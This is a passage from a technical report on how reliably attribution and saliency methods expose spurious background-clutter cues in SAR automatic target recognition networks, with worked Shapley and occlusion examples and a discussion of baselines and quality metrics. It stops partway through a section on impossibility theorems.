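# Reliability of Saliency and Attribution Explanations for Target Recognition Neural Networks

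## Target recognition networks and the reviewer's question

Automatic target recognition uses a computer to find or name objects of military interest, such as tanks, trucks, ships and aircraft, in sensor data. Most recent research uses neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure tunes on labelled example images. Nobody writes down the rule such a network uses to tell a tank from a truck, and it can't simply be read off the weights after training.

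Attribution maps, also called saliency maps or heatmaps, are an attempt to get round this. An attribution map scores each pixel or region of an image for its supposed contribution to the network's output, and the scores are usually drawn as colours over the image. These maps can help a reviewer, who must judge before deployment whether a target classifier is fit for use. For example, high scores on the grass beside a tank may mean that something is wrong. How much the reviewer should trust the map depends partly on the network, partly on the sensor and partly on what the reviewer already suspects.

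### What the network takes in and puts out

Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, separates automatic systems, which act alone (such as a missile seeker in its last seconds of flight), from aided ones, which mark up an image and leave the decision to a person. He also orders four tasks from coarse to fine. Detection distinguishes a target from its surroundings, classification a tracked vehicle from a wheeled one, recognition a tank from a truck, and identification an M1 tank from a T72. Machine learning researchers use "classification" more loosely, for any step that picks a name from a fixed list, and this report uses that looser sense from here on.

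A target recognition classifier takes in a small cropped image containing one object. The crop is a grid of numbers, 16,384 of them for a single-channel image of 128 by 128 pixels. The network outputs one number per class, called the class score, and a final formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. An ordinary classifier cannot answer "none of these", so it will name a vehicle even when the crop shows an empty field.

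A detector takes in a whole scene and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence. Evaluators compare those boxes with the true positions of the targets and count a box over empty ground as a false alarm, so location errors lower the detector's score. A classifier that is only given crops centred on the vehicle never has to locate anything, and nothing in its training penalises it for basing its label on the edges of the picture.

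### Three kinds of image

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses and builds an image from their echoes. NASA Earthdata calculates that a satellite working at a wavelength of about 5 cm would need an antenna about 4,250 m long to resolve 10 m on the ground. SAR simulates this long antenna by combining the echoes that a short one collects as it moves.

Brightness in a SAR image is the strength of the returning echo and has little to do with how an object looks to the eye. Man-made objects tend to have corners that reflect the pulse straight back, so they appear as bright spots. Calm water reflects the pulse away and appears black. Rough ground is brighter, and NASA Earthdata notes that it gets brighter still when wet. The radar points sideways and sorts echoes by arrival time, so the top of a tall object can appear nearer to the sensor than its base, as if the object had toppled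 over.

A SAR crop of a vehicle has three regions. The target is a cluster of strong points near the centre. The shadow is the dark area behind it that the radar beam does not reach. Everything else is clutter, the return from the ground and vegetation. The shadow lies outside the vehicle, but Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that someone who knows the viewing geometry can use it to work out the target's shape and height. An attribution map that highlights the shadow is therefore not by itself a sign of a fault.

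Belloni and colleagues also write that an untrained person cannot tell different targets apart in SAR images, and that the work needs specialised operators. This makes attribution maps harder to check on SAR images than on photographs. A reviewer can see that a highlighted patch in a photograph is a turret, but in a SAR image the patch is a few bright dots among many, and the reviewer may not know whether those dots should matter.

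Infrared cameras record heat, so one tank can give very different images in a single day. DSIAC (2019), a US defence information centre, describes collections that cover cold vehicles with the engine off and hot ones that have been running, at all hours and under different amounts of sun. Ratches adds that season, movement, firing and rain also change a vehicle's signature. If a dataset builder photographed all the tanks after a drive and all the trucks after a night in the yard, the training data would not distinguish a difference in temperature from a difference between tanks and trucks.

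Electro-optical images, in the narrow sense, are ordinary photographs that record visible light. *Opening the Black-Box* (Höhl, Obadic and colleagues, 2024), a review of explanation methods in remote sensing, observes that these methods were typically designed for such images. Electro-optical cameras need light, but SAR and infrared sensors work at night. SAR reveals the sensor's position by transmitting, a drawback that *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) weighs against SAR's long range and ability to work in any weather.

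Military imagery is often classified, and flying a radar costs far more than taking photographs. The standard research dataset, MSTAR, was more than 20 years old when *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, an article on simulated radar images, appeared. The article gives cost as the likely reason for MSTAR's age.

### MSTAR and its two degrees

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a set of airborne radar images of ground vehicles that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory produced in the 1990s. It has a resolution of 30 cm. The usual version has ten classes:

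- the T62 and T72 tanks
- the BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60 and BTR70 armoured vehicles
- the 2S1 gun, the ZSU-23/4 air defence vehicle, the ZIL131 truck and the D7 bulldozer

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that more than half of studies in the field still rely on the MSTAR dataset, and introduces a much larger replacement. Networks now score about 99% on MSTAR.

The standard experiment trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and tests on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. The depression angle is the angle between the horizontal and the radar's line of sight down to the target. The two-degree difference is small. On flat ground, a vehicle 2.5 m high casts a radar shadow about 8.2 m long at 17 degrees and 9.3 m long at 15 degrees.

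Very little else changes between the two sets. According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), they contain the same vehicles in the same configuration, at the same positions in the environment, and the radar's viewing directions are almost all identical. The image counts tabulated by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf show three individual vehicles each for the BMP2 and T72 classes and only one for each of the other eight, so the ZIL131 images in MSTAR all show the same truck on the same piece of grass.

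The grass could help a network tell the targets apart, even though the scenes are all flat grassland and look much alike to a person. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the height, sparseness and water content of vegetation all affect how it scatters radar. If the truck stood on slightly damper ground than the T62, its clutter would be a little brighter in every training image. A network that learned to associate brighter ground with the truck would lower its training error, which is all that training optimizes. The rule would also work on the truck's test images, which show the same damp ground from an angle two degrees lower.

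Researchers keep a separate test set precisely to expose rules that only work on the training images. It can expose them only where the two sets differ, and in MSTAR the ground does not differ much. Li and colleagues summarise the link with the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the mean pixel value of the target region, m_tar, with that of the clutter, m_clu:

SCR = 20 log₁₀ (m_tar / m_clu) decibels

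A target four times as bright as its surroundings has a ratio of about 12 decibels. The ratio differs between classes, but each class has a similar ratio in training and in testing. This pattern is one form of background correlation, a link in a dataset between a target's class and the clutter around it. Another form is a link between the class and the clutter's texture, or spatial pattern.

The damp-ground story is only an illustration. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, notes that the collection details that might explain the correlation are not public. But the correlation clearly exists. Specialists have warned about it since 2004, and networks given only the clutter still identify the vehicle far more often than they would by guessing.

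### A sensible map, a faithful map and a sound network

A spurious feature is a property of the training images that predicts the label there but has no real connection to the target. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of a blue background that helps a network recognise boats. The paper also derives a trade-off for a regression model, which implies that using such a feature can improve results on data like the training data. More careful training may therefore not remove the problem, because those results are the only measure the training procedure has.

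In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a spurious signal as one that encodes the output but has no meaningful connection to the process that generates the data. They add that judging whether a signal is spurious requires domain expertise. In SAR images, for example, a vehicle's radar shadow is as far from its bodywork as some of the clutter is, so recognizing the shadow as a legitimate feature requires knowing how radar works.

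The other term, "faithful", describes an attribution map whose scores match what the network uses, whether or not the map looks sensible to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the network would already understand the network and would not need the explanation.

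If users do better with the maps than without them, that still doesn't prove the maps show how the network reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the software is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the software reached its answers.

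People tend to confuse three questions about a saliency map: whether it looks sensible, whether it matches what the network uses, and whether the network uses the right thing. Suppose a network has learned to recognise the T72 entirely from the grass around it. A faithful map of one of its decisions has to be bright over the grass and blank over the tank, so it looks wrong. A map of the same decision that highlights the whole tank looks right, but it misrepresents what the network used. A reviewer who chooses the method whose map looks more reasonable will choose the one that produced the false map, and will then approve the network.

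When Adebayo and colleagues train a network to depend on a planted signal, they know what a correct map should show for an image with that signal: the signal and nothing else. Höhl and colleagues note that ordinary networks have no such known answer, so researchers use indirect tests of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which is about language software, still calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model.

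Maps may still be useful despite this. Jacovi and Goldberg think a perfectly faithful method will probably never be found, and prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given network, task or kind of input. That standard is more practical for a reviewer, but it means that good results on photographs of dogs do not automatically carry over to radar images of tanks.

### Confirming and finding

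The reviewer wants to know whether the network relies on a spurious feature. This question has two forms, one harder than the other.

In the first case, the reviewer already suspects a particular feature. Somebody has said that the MSTAR clutter reveals the class, and the reviewer must confirm or dismiss that claim for this network. The reviewer can choose images that contain the suspected feature, compute the map for the class the feature is supposed to favour, and check one known location. Adebayo and colleagues recommend this procedure for visible features.

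In the second case, nobody suspects a problem, so the map has to reveal it. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. Even a faithful map can mark the tag only if it appears in the X-rays she examines, and she still has to notice it and see that it matters.

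MSTAR is easier for a reviewer than the X-ray case in one respect, because every image contains clutter. Today's reviewer also knows to check it. A reviewer in the 1990s, before the warnings about the dataset, would have had to discover the problem, and might well have dismissed some colour on the grass as noise. The signal-to-clutter ratio is a further difficulty because it is a relation between two regions. A network that used it would depend on both the vehicle's pixels and the ground's, so a map with colour on both would be faithful. A reviewer who did not suspect the ground could easily conclude from that map that the network relies mainly on the vehicle.

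## How attribution methods compute their maps

Different attribution methods often produce different maps of the same decision because they compute different quantities. If a map highlights grass, it might mean that slightly changing the grass would change the class score, or that removing the grass would lower the score. A reviewer has to know which quantity the map shows before interpreting it.

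The methods also differ in the access they need to the network. Höhl and colleagues separate backpropagation methods, which use the network's internals, from perturbation methods, which alter the image and record how the output changes. If a supplier delivers a classifier as a sealed program, the reviewer can run only perturbation methods.

In the formulas below, x is the image, xᵢ is one of its pixels, and f(x) is the score for the class being examined.

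### Gradient methods

The plain gradient is the simplest map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. There, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score:

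Mᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

A single backward pass computes all these derivatives. It is the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, extended to the pixels. A high value means that a tiny change in the pixel's brightness would have a relatively large effect on the class score. This measures how sensitive the score is to the pixel, which can differ a lot from how much the pixel contributes to the score. If a turret is so distinctive that dimming it slightly barely changes the score, its gradient is close to zero even though the score would fall sharply without it. This is called saturation. The absolute value also does not show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

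Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

Gᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes multiplying the gradient by the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier. The maps look sharper than plain gradients, but *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, and that a pixel with the value 0 can never show up. If 0 means black, the map for a black ball on a white background will not show the ball, even when the network recognises it correctly.

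SmoothGrad deals with a different defect. Gradient maps tend to look like static, and Smilkov and colleagues found that a pixel's derivative can swing sharply between two images that a person cannot tell apart. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image n times and average the resulting maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

The maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20% of the image's brightness range, and changed little beyond 50 noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise pushes some pixels outside the range of valid values, which adds noise to the map itself. Radar shadows are vulnerable to this because a shadow pixel with a brightness of zero becomes negative in about half of the copies, and no image of echo strength contains negative brightness.

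Smilkov and colleagues had no known correct maps for comparison, so they judged maps partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. If a network relies on background clutter, this criterion favours maps that wrongly highlight the object.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. An ordinary backward pass stops at any unit whose input was negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also stop it wherever the returning signal is negative:

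signal passed back = signal received, if the unit's input and the signal received are both positive; otherwise 0

The deconvolution method of Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, checks only the returning signal. Springenberg and colleagues say that neither deconvolution nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient, so their attribution scores have no exact meaning in terms of the class score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, add that neither method can show evidence against a class. Both methods produce crisp maps, but Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which guided backpropagation gives nearly identical maps for the two animals. A reviewer would learn little from such a map about why a network answered "T72" and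 not "T62".

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates saturation with the single-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, although x is responsible for the whole output.

Their method, integrated gradients, requires a baseline x′, a set of pixel values that stands for absence. An all-black image is the common choice. The computer blends gradually from the baseline to the real image, takes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies by the distance travelled:

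IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives the input a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

When the integral is computed exactly, integrated gradients scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the network's output for the image and for the baseline. This property is called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that approximating the integral with 20 to 300 steps usually brings the sum within 5% of this difference, and they advise users to check it. The check can reveal an inaccurate approximation, but it can't show that the method divided the total correctly among the pixels.

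### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. The responses of one filter form a grid called a feature map. Grids in later layers are coarser, and their cells respond to larger structures such as parts of objects. Grad-CAM uses the last of these layers. It averages the gradient over each feature map Aₖ, which has Z cells, to get a weight for that map, and then adds up the weighted maps:

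αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j)

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

A high value means that features which raise the class score are active in that part of the image. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so regions that count against the class don't show up on the map.

For two standard networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. On a crop 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 pixels wide. Software then stretches the grid smoothly to the size of the picture, which hides how little detail it contains. If a radar network shrank a 128-pixel crop by the same factor, its map would have only 8 by 8 cells, and a single cell could include the edge of a vehicle, part of its shadow and some grass.

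### Occlusion, and an example with three regions

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. They wanted to know whether the network was finding the object or just using its surroundings, which is the reviewer's question too. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball", because there was a ball in the picture. The score of a patch P is the loss from covering it:

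O(P) = f(x) − f(x with P covered)

The patch size limits the detail of an occlusion map. *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), a study from Sandia National Laboratories, used a closely related method called feature ablation, which divides the image into non-overlapping patches. The patches were 3 pixels square, so a crop of 128 by 128 pixels takes about 1,850 runs of the network.

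Covering one piece at a time has a weakness that a small example makes clear. Suppose a classifier receives a radar image with three regions: target T, clutter C and shadow S. Its class scores for every combination of regions are:

| Regions present | Class score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| T | 6 |
| C | 5 |
| S | 0 |
| T and C | 8 |
| T and S | 7 |
| C and S | 5 |
| T, C and S | 9 |

Removing one region at a time from the full image gives:

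- T: 9 − 5 = 4
- C: 9 − 7 = 2
- S: 9 − 8 = 1

Clutter alone produces 5 points, nearly as many as the target's 6, but it appears to have only half the target's influence because their evidence overlaps. Together they produce 8 points rather than 11, so either one can supply 3 of those points. When the clutter is removed, the target still supplies those 3, and the score falls by only 5 − 3 = 2. The closer the target comes to being sufficient alone, the less the score changes when the clutter is removed. If each region could produce the full 9 points alone, removing either would change nothing, and the map would be blank on the grass even though the grass was enough to identify the vehicle.

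### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are image regions. Start from an image with nothing in it, add the regions one by one, and note how much each raises the class score. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all of them, as *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) sets out. With three regions there are six orders:

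| Order | T adds | C adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, C, S | 6 − 0 = 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 9 − 8 = 1 |
| T, S, C | 6 − 0 = 6 | 9 − 7 = 2 | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| C, T, S | 8 − 5 = 3 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 9 − 8 = 1 |
| C, S, T | 9 − 5 = 4 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| S, T, C | 7 − 0 = 7 | 9 − 7 = 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| S, C, T | 9 − 5 = 4 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Total | 30 | 21 | 3 |
| Average | **5** | **3.5** | **0.5** |

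The three values add up to 9, the score of the full image, whereas the score drops from single removals add up to only 7. Clutter now gets 3.5 points because the method splits the 3 overlapping points evenly between clutter and target. The shadow adds 1 point only when the target is present, so the two share that point.

Li and colleagues, who apply the method to regions of radar images, write the same average as a sum over groups of regions. If N is the set of all regions and v(G) is the class score when only the regions in group G are present, then

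φᵢ = Σ [ |G|! (|N| − |G| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [v(G ∪ {i}) − v(G)]

where the sum covers every group G that leaves out region i. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) uses the three regions of the example, cut out with outlines from an annotation set called SARBake, though it shares out a normalised confidence and not the class score.

The number of combinations doubles with each added region, from 8 for three regions to 1,024 for ten. Evaluating every combination is infeasible when each of the 16,384 pixels in a radar crop is a player, so practical methods either work with a few regions or approximate the result.

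Completeness does not determine how credit is divided among inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either one somewhat subjective.

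### LIME, KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP

LIME fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour around one image. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) divides the procedure into three steps:

1. A segmentation program cuts the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. The computer hides random sets of superpixels and runs the network on each altered image.
3. A regression finds the score for each superpixel that best predicts the network's outputs.

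Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. The regression chooses the superpixel scores φ that minimise

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢz′ᵢ)]²

where z is an altered image and z′ᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original image grows. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many superpixels may have a score. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used the default settings of their software, 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images.

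The weighting affects how much of the score is attributed to clutter. If an image's weight halves with each region removed in the three-region example, fitting all eight scores gives T 4.67, C 3 and S 0.67. These values lie between the single-removal values and the Shapley values. A steeper weighting moves them closer to the single-removal values, which understate the clutter.

Dividing an image into superpixels, LIME's first step, is harder with radar. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that image noise can greatly disturb how superpixels form and so change which areas LIME marks as relevant. SAR images are full of speckle, a grainy pattern unrelated to the edges of objects. If a superpixel straddles the edge of a vehicle, LIME cannot separate the vehicle from the background.

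Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that showing and hiding superpixels cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image. Hiding patches of target or clutter is likewise a clumsy way to probe the signal-to-clutter ratio, because the ratio depends on both.

KernelSHAP uses the same regression with different weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that the regression recovers the Shapley values if an image with m of M regions visible has the weight

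π = (M − 1) / [C(M, m) × m × (M − m)]

where C(M, m) is the number of ways to choose m regions out of M. With three regions, every image that shows one or two of them has a weight of ⅓. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full image, which forces the fit to match those two exactly. The fit then returns 5, 3.5 and 0.5. With dozens of regions the computer can try only a sample of the combinations, and the answer becomes an estimate. Bauer and colleagues found their KernelSHAP maps noisy and blamed the large square regions, which covered both target and background.

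GradientSHAP, or expected gradients, is closer to integrated gradients. It draws k baselines at random, picks one random point on the path from each baseline to the image, and averages:

EGᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ (xᵢ − x′ᵢⱼ) × ∂f(x′ⱼ + αⱼ(x − x′ⱼ))/∂xᵢ

where x′ⱼ is the j-th baseline and αⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1. Under certain assumptions the result approximates Shapley values for single pixels, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

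| Method | Needs | Finest detail | Typical work per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, input times gradient | Weights | Pixel | 1 backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | Weights | Pixel | About 50 backward passes |
| Guided backpropagation | Weights | Pixel | 1 altered backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | Pixel | 20 to 300 backward passes |
| Grad-CAM | Weights | Cell of the last feature map | 1 partial backward pass |
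| Occlusion | Outputs | Patch | 1 run per patch position |
| LIME | Outputs | Superpixel | About 1,000 runs |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs | Region | 2 to the power of the number of regions |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs | Region | A sample of those combinations |
| GradientSHAP | Weights | Pixel | 1 backward pass per baseline |

### The baseline problem in radar

A network requires a value for every pixel, so removing a region of an image means replacing its pixels with other values. The choice of those values can determine the result.

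Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline for photographs because a black image signifies the absence of objects. In a radar image, black often indicates that an object is present, as when a tank casts a shadow. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients along the path by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the pixel and the baseline. For a dark pixel and a black baseline this difference is close to zero, so the pixel receives almost no attribution, whatever the gradients are. Occlusion and Shapley values fail in the same way with a black baseline, because replacing a black region with black leaves the image unchanged.

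If removed regions are filled with black and the shadow in the three-region example is already perfectly black, removing the shadow doesn't change the image or its score. Each combination without the shadow therefore gets the same score as the one that adds it. The example's scores with the shadow included are 0 for S, 7 for T and S, 5 for C and S, and 9 for all three. The Shapley values become 5.5 for T, 3.5 for C and 0 for S. The half point previously credited to the shadow now goes to the target, and a reader of the map would conclude that the network ignores shadows.

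Bauer and colleagues warn about this effect and suggest using deconvolution, plain gradients or input times gradient to study shadows. The plain gradient avoids the problem because it doesn't multiply by brightness, although it only measures the effect of brightening the shadow slightly. But input times gradient still has the problem, because it multiplies the gradient by a value close to zero, as with the black ball. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that, for one class of networks, input times gradient equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

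Many programs subtract the average brightness from an image before it reaches the network, which can reverse all this. Zero then represents mid-grey and shadow pixels have negative values, so the shadow can receive credit again. The term "zero baseline" in a report is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows how the images were prepared.

Black is also an awkward replacement for clutter. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) divides radar images into target and clutter, sets absent regions to 0, and describes the resulting Shapley values as a rough estimate of the clutter's effect. Blackening the clutter removes its texture, but it also makes the target infinitely brighter than its surroundings, which no training image shows.

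Random noise is an alternative to a black baseline, and it differs from a dark shadow, so the shadow can receive credit. But a block of noise may be as far from the network's training images as a block of black, and the score may drop for that reason alone. The result also varies with the random draw and the average brightness of the noise, which is a reason to average over many baselines. The map also depends on how those baselines are made. Bauer and colleagues describe GradientSHAP baselines as the input image with noise added. These copies still contain the tank, its shadow and the grass, so the map explains only the difference between the image and a grainier version of it.

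A clutter-like baseline fills the hole with ordinary ground. This works well for the target and the shadow, because the altered image looks like a field without a tank, or a tank without a shadow, and the filling is close to the training data. It can fail for the clutter itself, because replacing grass with more grass from the same scene leaves the brightness and texture that reveal the class. The clutter then gets almost no credit, just as the shadow gets almost none with a black baseline. To avoid this, the replacement has to come from scenes of other classes. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* proposes replacing LIME's grey with a plausible filling generated by software. That filling would have the same problem if the software copied the surrounding grass.

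Lundberg and Lee have a more principled definition, in which the absent parts vary over the values they could plausibly take given the remaining parts. Software usually assumes for simplicity that the parts are independent. But a vehicle's shadow depends on the vehicle, so this assumption produces images of tanks with the shadows of trucks.

Sundararajan and colleagues also advise picking a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores explain the output itself rather than its difference from the baseline's output. Such a baseline is easier to find with a thousand classes than with ten, because the class probabilities must add up to one. On a blank image, a ten-class radar network gives its classes an average probability of 10%, and it may well favour one of them strongly.

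### Measures of map quality

Since looking at maps is a poor way to judge them, researchers also compute numerical scores.

**Faithfulness correlation** compares a map's scores with the effect of removing pixels. The test adds up the map scores of a random set of pixels, replaces those pixels with a baseline and records how much the class score falls. It repeats this for many sets, then calculates the correlation between the summed map scores and the falls in class score. A high correlation means that removing pixels with higher map scores tends to lower the class score more.

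The measure has the same problems as removal. Applied to the example one region at a time, it gives the single-removal scores a perfect 1, because it compares maps against those same scores, and gives the Shapley values 0.93. The single-removal map therefore scores higher even though it understates the clutter. With a black baseline, the measure would also give a higher score to a map that leaves out the shadow.

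**Deletion and insertion** use only the ranking of the pixels. Deletion removes pixels from the highest score down, and a steep fall in the class score counts as good. Insertion starts from the baseline and adds them in the same order, and a steep rise counts as good. The usual summary is the area under the curve. In the example, single removal and Shapley values both rank the regions T, C, S. For both methods, deletion gives class scores of 9, 5, 0, 0 and insertion gives 0, 6, 8, 9, so they tie even though they assign different values to the clutter. Sundararajan and colleagues object that deletion can produce unnatural images, and that the score may fall simply because the network has never seen anything like them.

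**Average sensitivity** measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. It is the average distance between the original image's map and the maps of slightly altered copies. Lower values are considered better, on the assumption that similar images should have similar maps, but a method that produced the same map for every image would also score zero, the best possible value.

**Sparseness** measures how concentrated a map is, usually with the Gini index that economists apply to incomes. With the d pixel scores sorted from smallest to largest as v₁ to v_d, and V as their sum,

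Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ (vₖ/V) × (d − k + 0.5)/d

A map's sparsity score is 0 if the attribution is spread evenly and almost 1 if it is all on one pixel. Sparse maps are easier to read, so researchers tend to treat a high score as good. But if a network relies on the texture of a whole field, the faithful map is spread over all of it and gets a low score.

**Localisation scores** measure the extent to which a map's high values fall inside a chosen region. The pointing game, which Selvaraju and colleagues use, counts how often the map's highest point lies on the object. For a region of n pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the share of the map's n highest-scoring pixels that lie in the region.

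These formulas take only a map and an outline as inputs, so someone could trace a tank, colour it in and get a perfect score without running a network. A localisation score therefore measures agreement with an expectation about where the evidence should be. It would measure faithfulness only if the network were already known to use the target and nothing else, which is what the reviewer is trying to find out. Bauer and colleagues similarly hold that a map can be valid even when it contradicts an expert, so they use localisation to interpret maps rather than to test them.

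Even when a map is faithful, a localisation score can hide how much credit clutter receives, because clutter covers far more pixels than the target. Suppose the target and the shadow in the example each cover 1,000 of the 16,384 pixels, and each region's Shapley value spreads evenly over its pixels. Each target pixel then gets 0.005 points and each clutter pixel about 0.00024, roughly 20 times less. The 1,000 highest-scoring pixels all lie on the target, so relevance rank accuracy is 100%, and the grass looks almost blank on screen. Yet the clutter holds 3.5 of the 9 points, or 39% of the credit, which adding up the scores by region would show.

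## Mathematical limits and the stability of attribution maps

A reviewer usually has no correct map to compare a network's map with. One response is to state axioms, which are rules that any sensible attribution method should obey, and prove which methods obey them. Researchers have since used the same kind of mathematics to prove what the maps cannot show.

### The axioms and what they leave open

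Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because none of the experiments they considered could tell a faulty method from a faulty network or an unnatural test image. Four of their axioms matter most here:

- Sensitivity: if the image and the baseline differ in one pixel and the outputs differ, that pixel gets a score other than zero. A companion rule gives zero to any pixel that the output never depends on.
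- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same map, however they work inside.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline.
- Linearity: the map of a weighted sum of two networks is the same weighted sum of their maps.

Plain gradients violate the sensitivity axiom because of saturation, and guided backpropagation violates it too. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy all four axioms. Among methods that add up gradients along a single path from the baseline to the image, integrated gradients is the only one that always treats interchangeable pixels alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such uniqueness proofs fix the type of method and the path in advance.

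The axioms govern how a method divides a total among the input pixels. They don't determine how the output would change if the clutter changed, which is what a reviewer wants to know. Implementation invariance requires identical maps only for networks that agree on every possible input, so it is also weaker than it sounds. Two networks that both score 99% on MSTAR may disagree on many other images, in which case the axiom allows their maps to differ.

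Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that their maps are correct. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. If integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign no importance to the grass around a target, the second map adds little evidence to the first.

### The impossibility theorems

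Suppose a network's output depends only on c, the brightness of the clutter. The image has c = 1 and the baseline has c = 0. Completeness then fixes the clutter's score at f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does elsewhere. Here are three such networks:

| Network | f(c) | Clutter's score | Effect of raising c from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| B | −10c up to c = 0.5, then 10(c − 1) | 0 | +1 |
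| C | 6c up to c = 0.5, then 3 | 3 | 0 |

A reviewer who sees a score of 0 cannot tell A, which ignores the clutter, from B, which reacts strongly to it. C gets a high score even though small changes in its clutter have no effect.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. They imagine a user who looks at a feature's score and must decide between two hypotheses about the network, for example that the output ignores small changes in the feature or that it responds to them. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

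1. The method is complete, and linear in the limited sense that when the network is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
2. The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the image that the user is asking about. A black image or a set of training images normally does.
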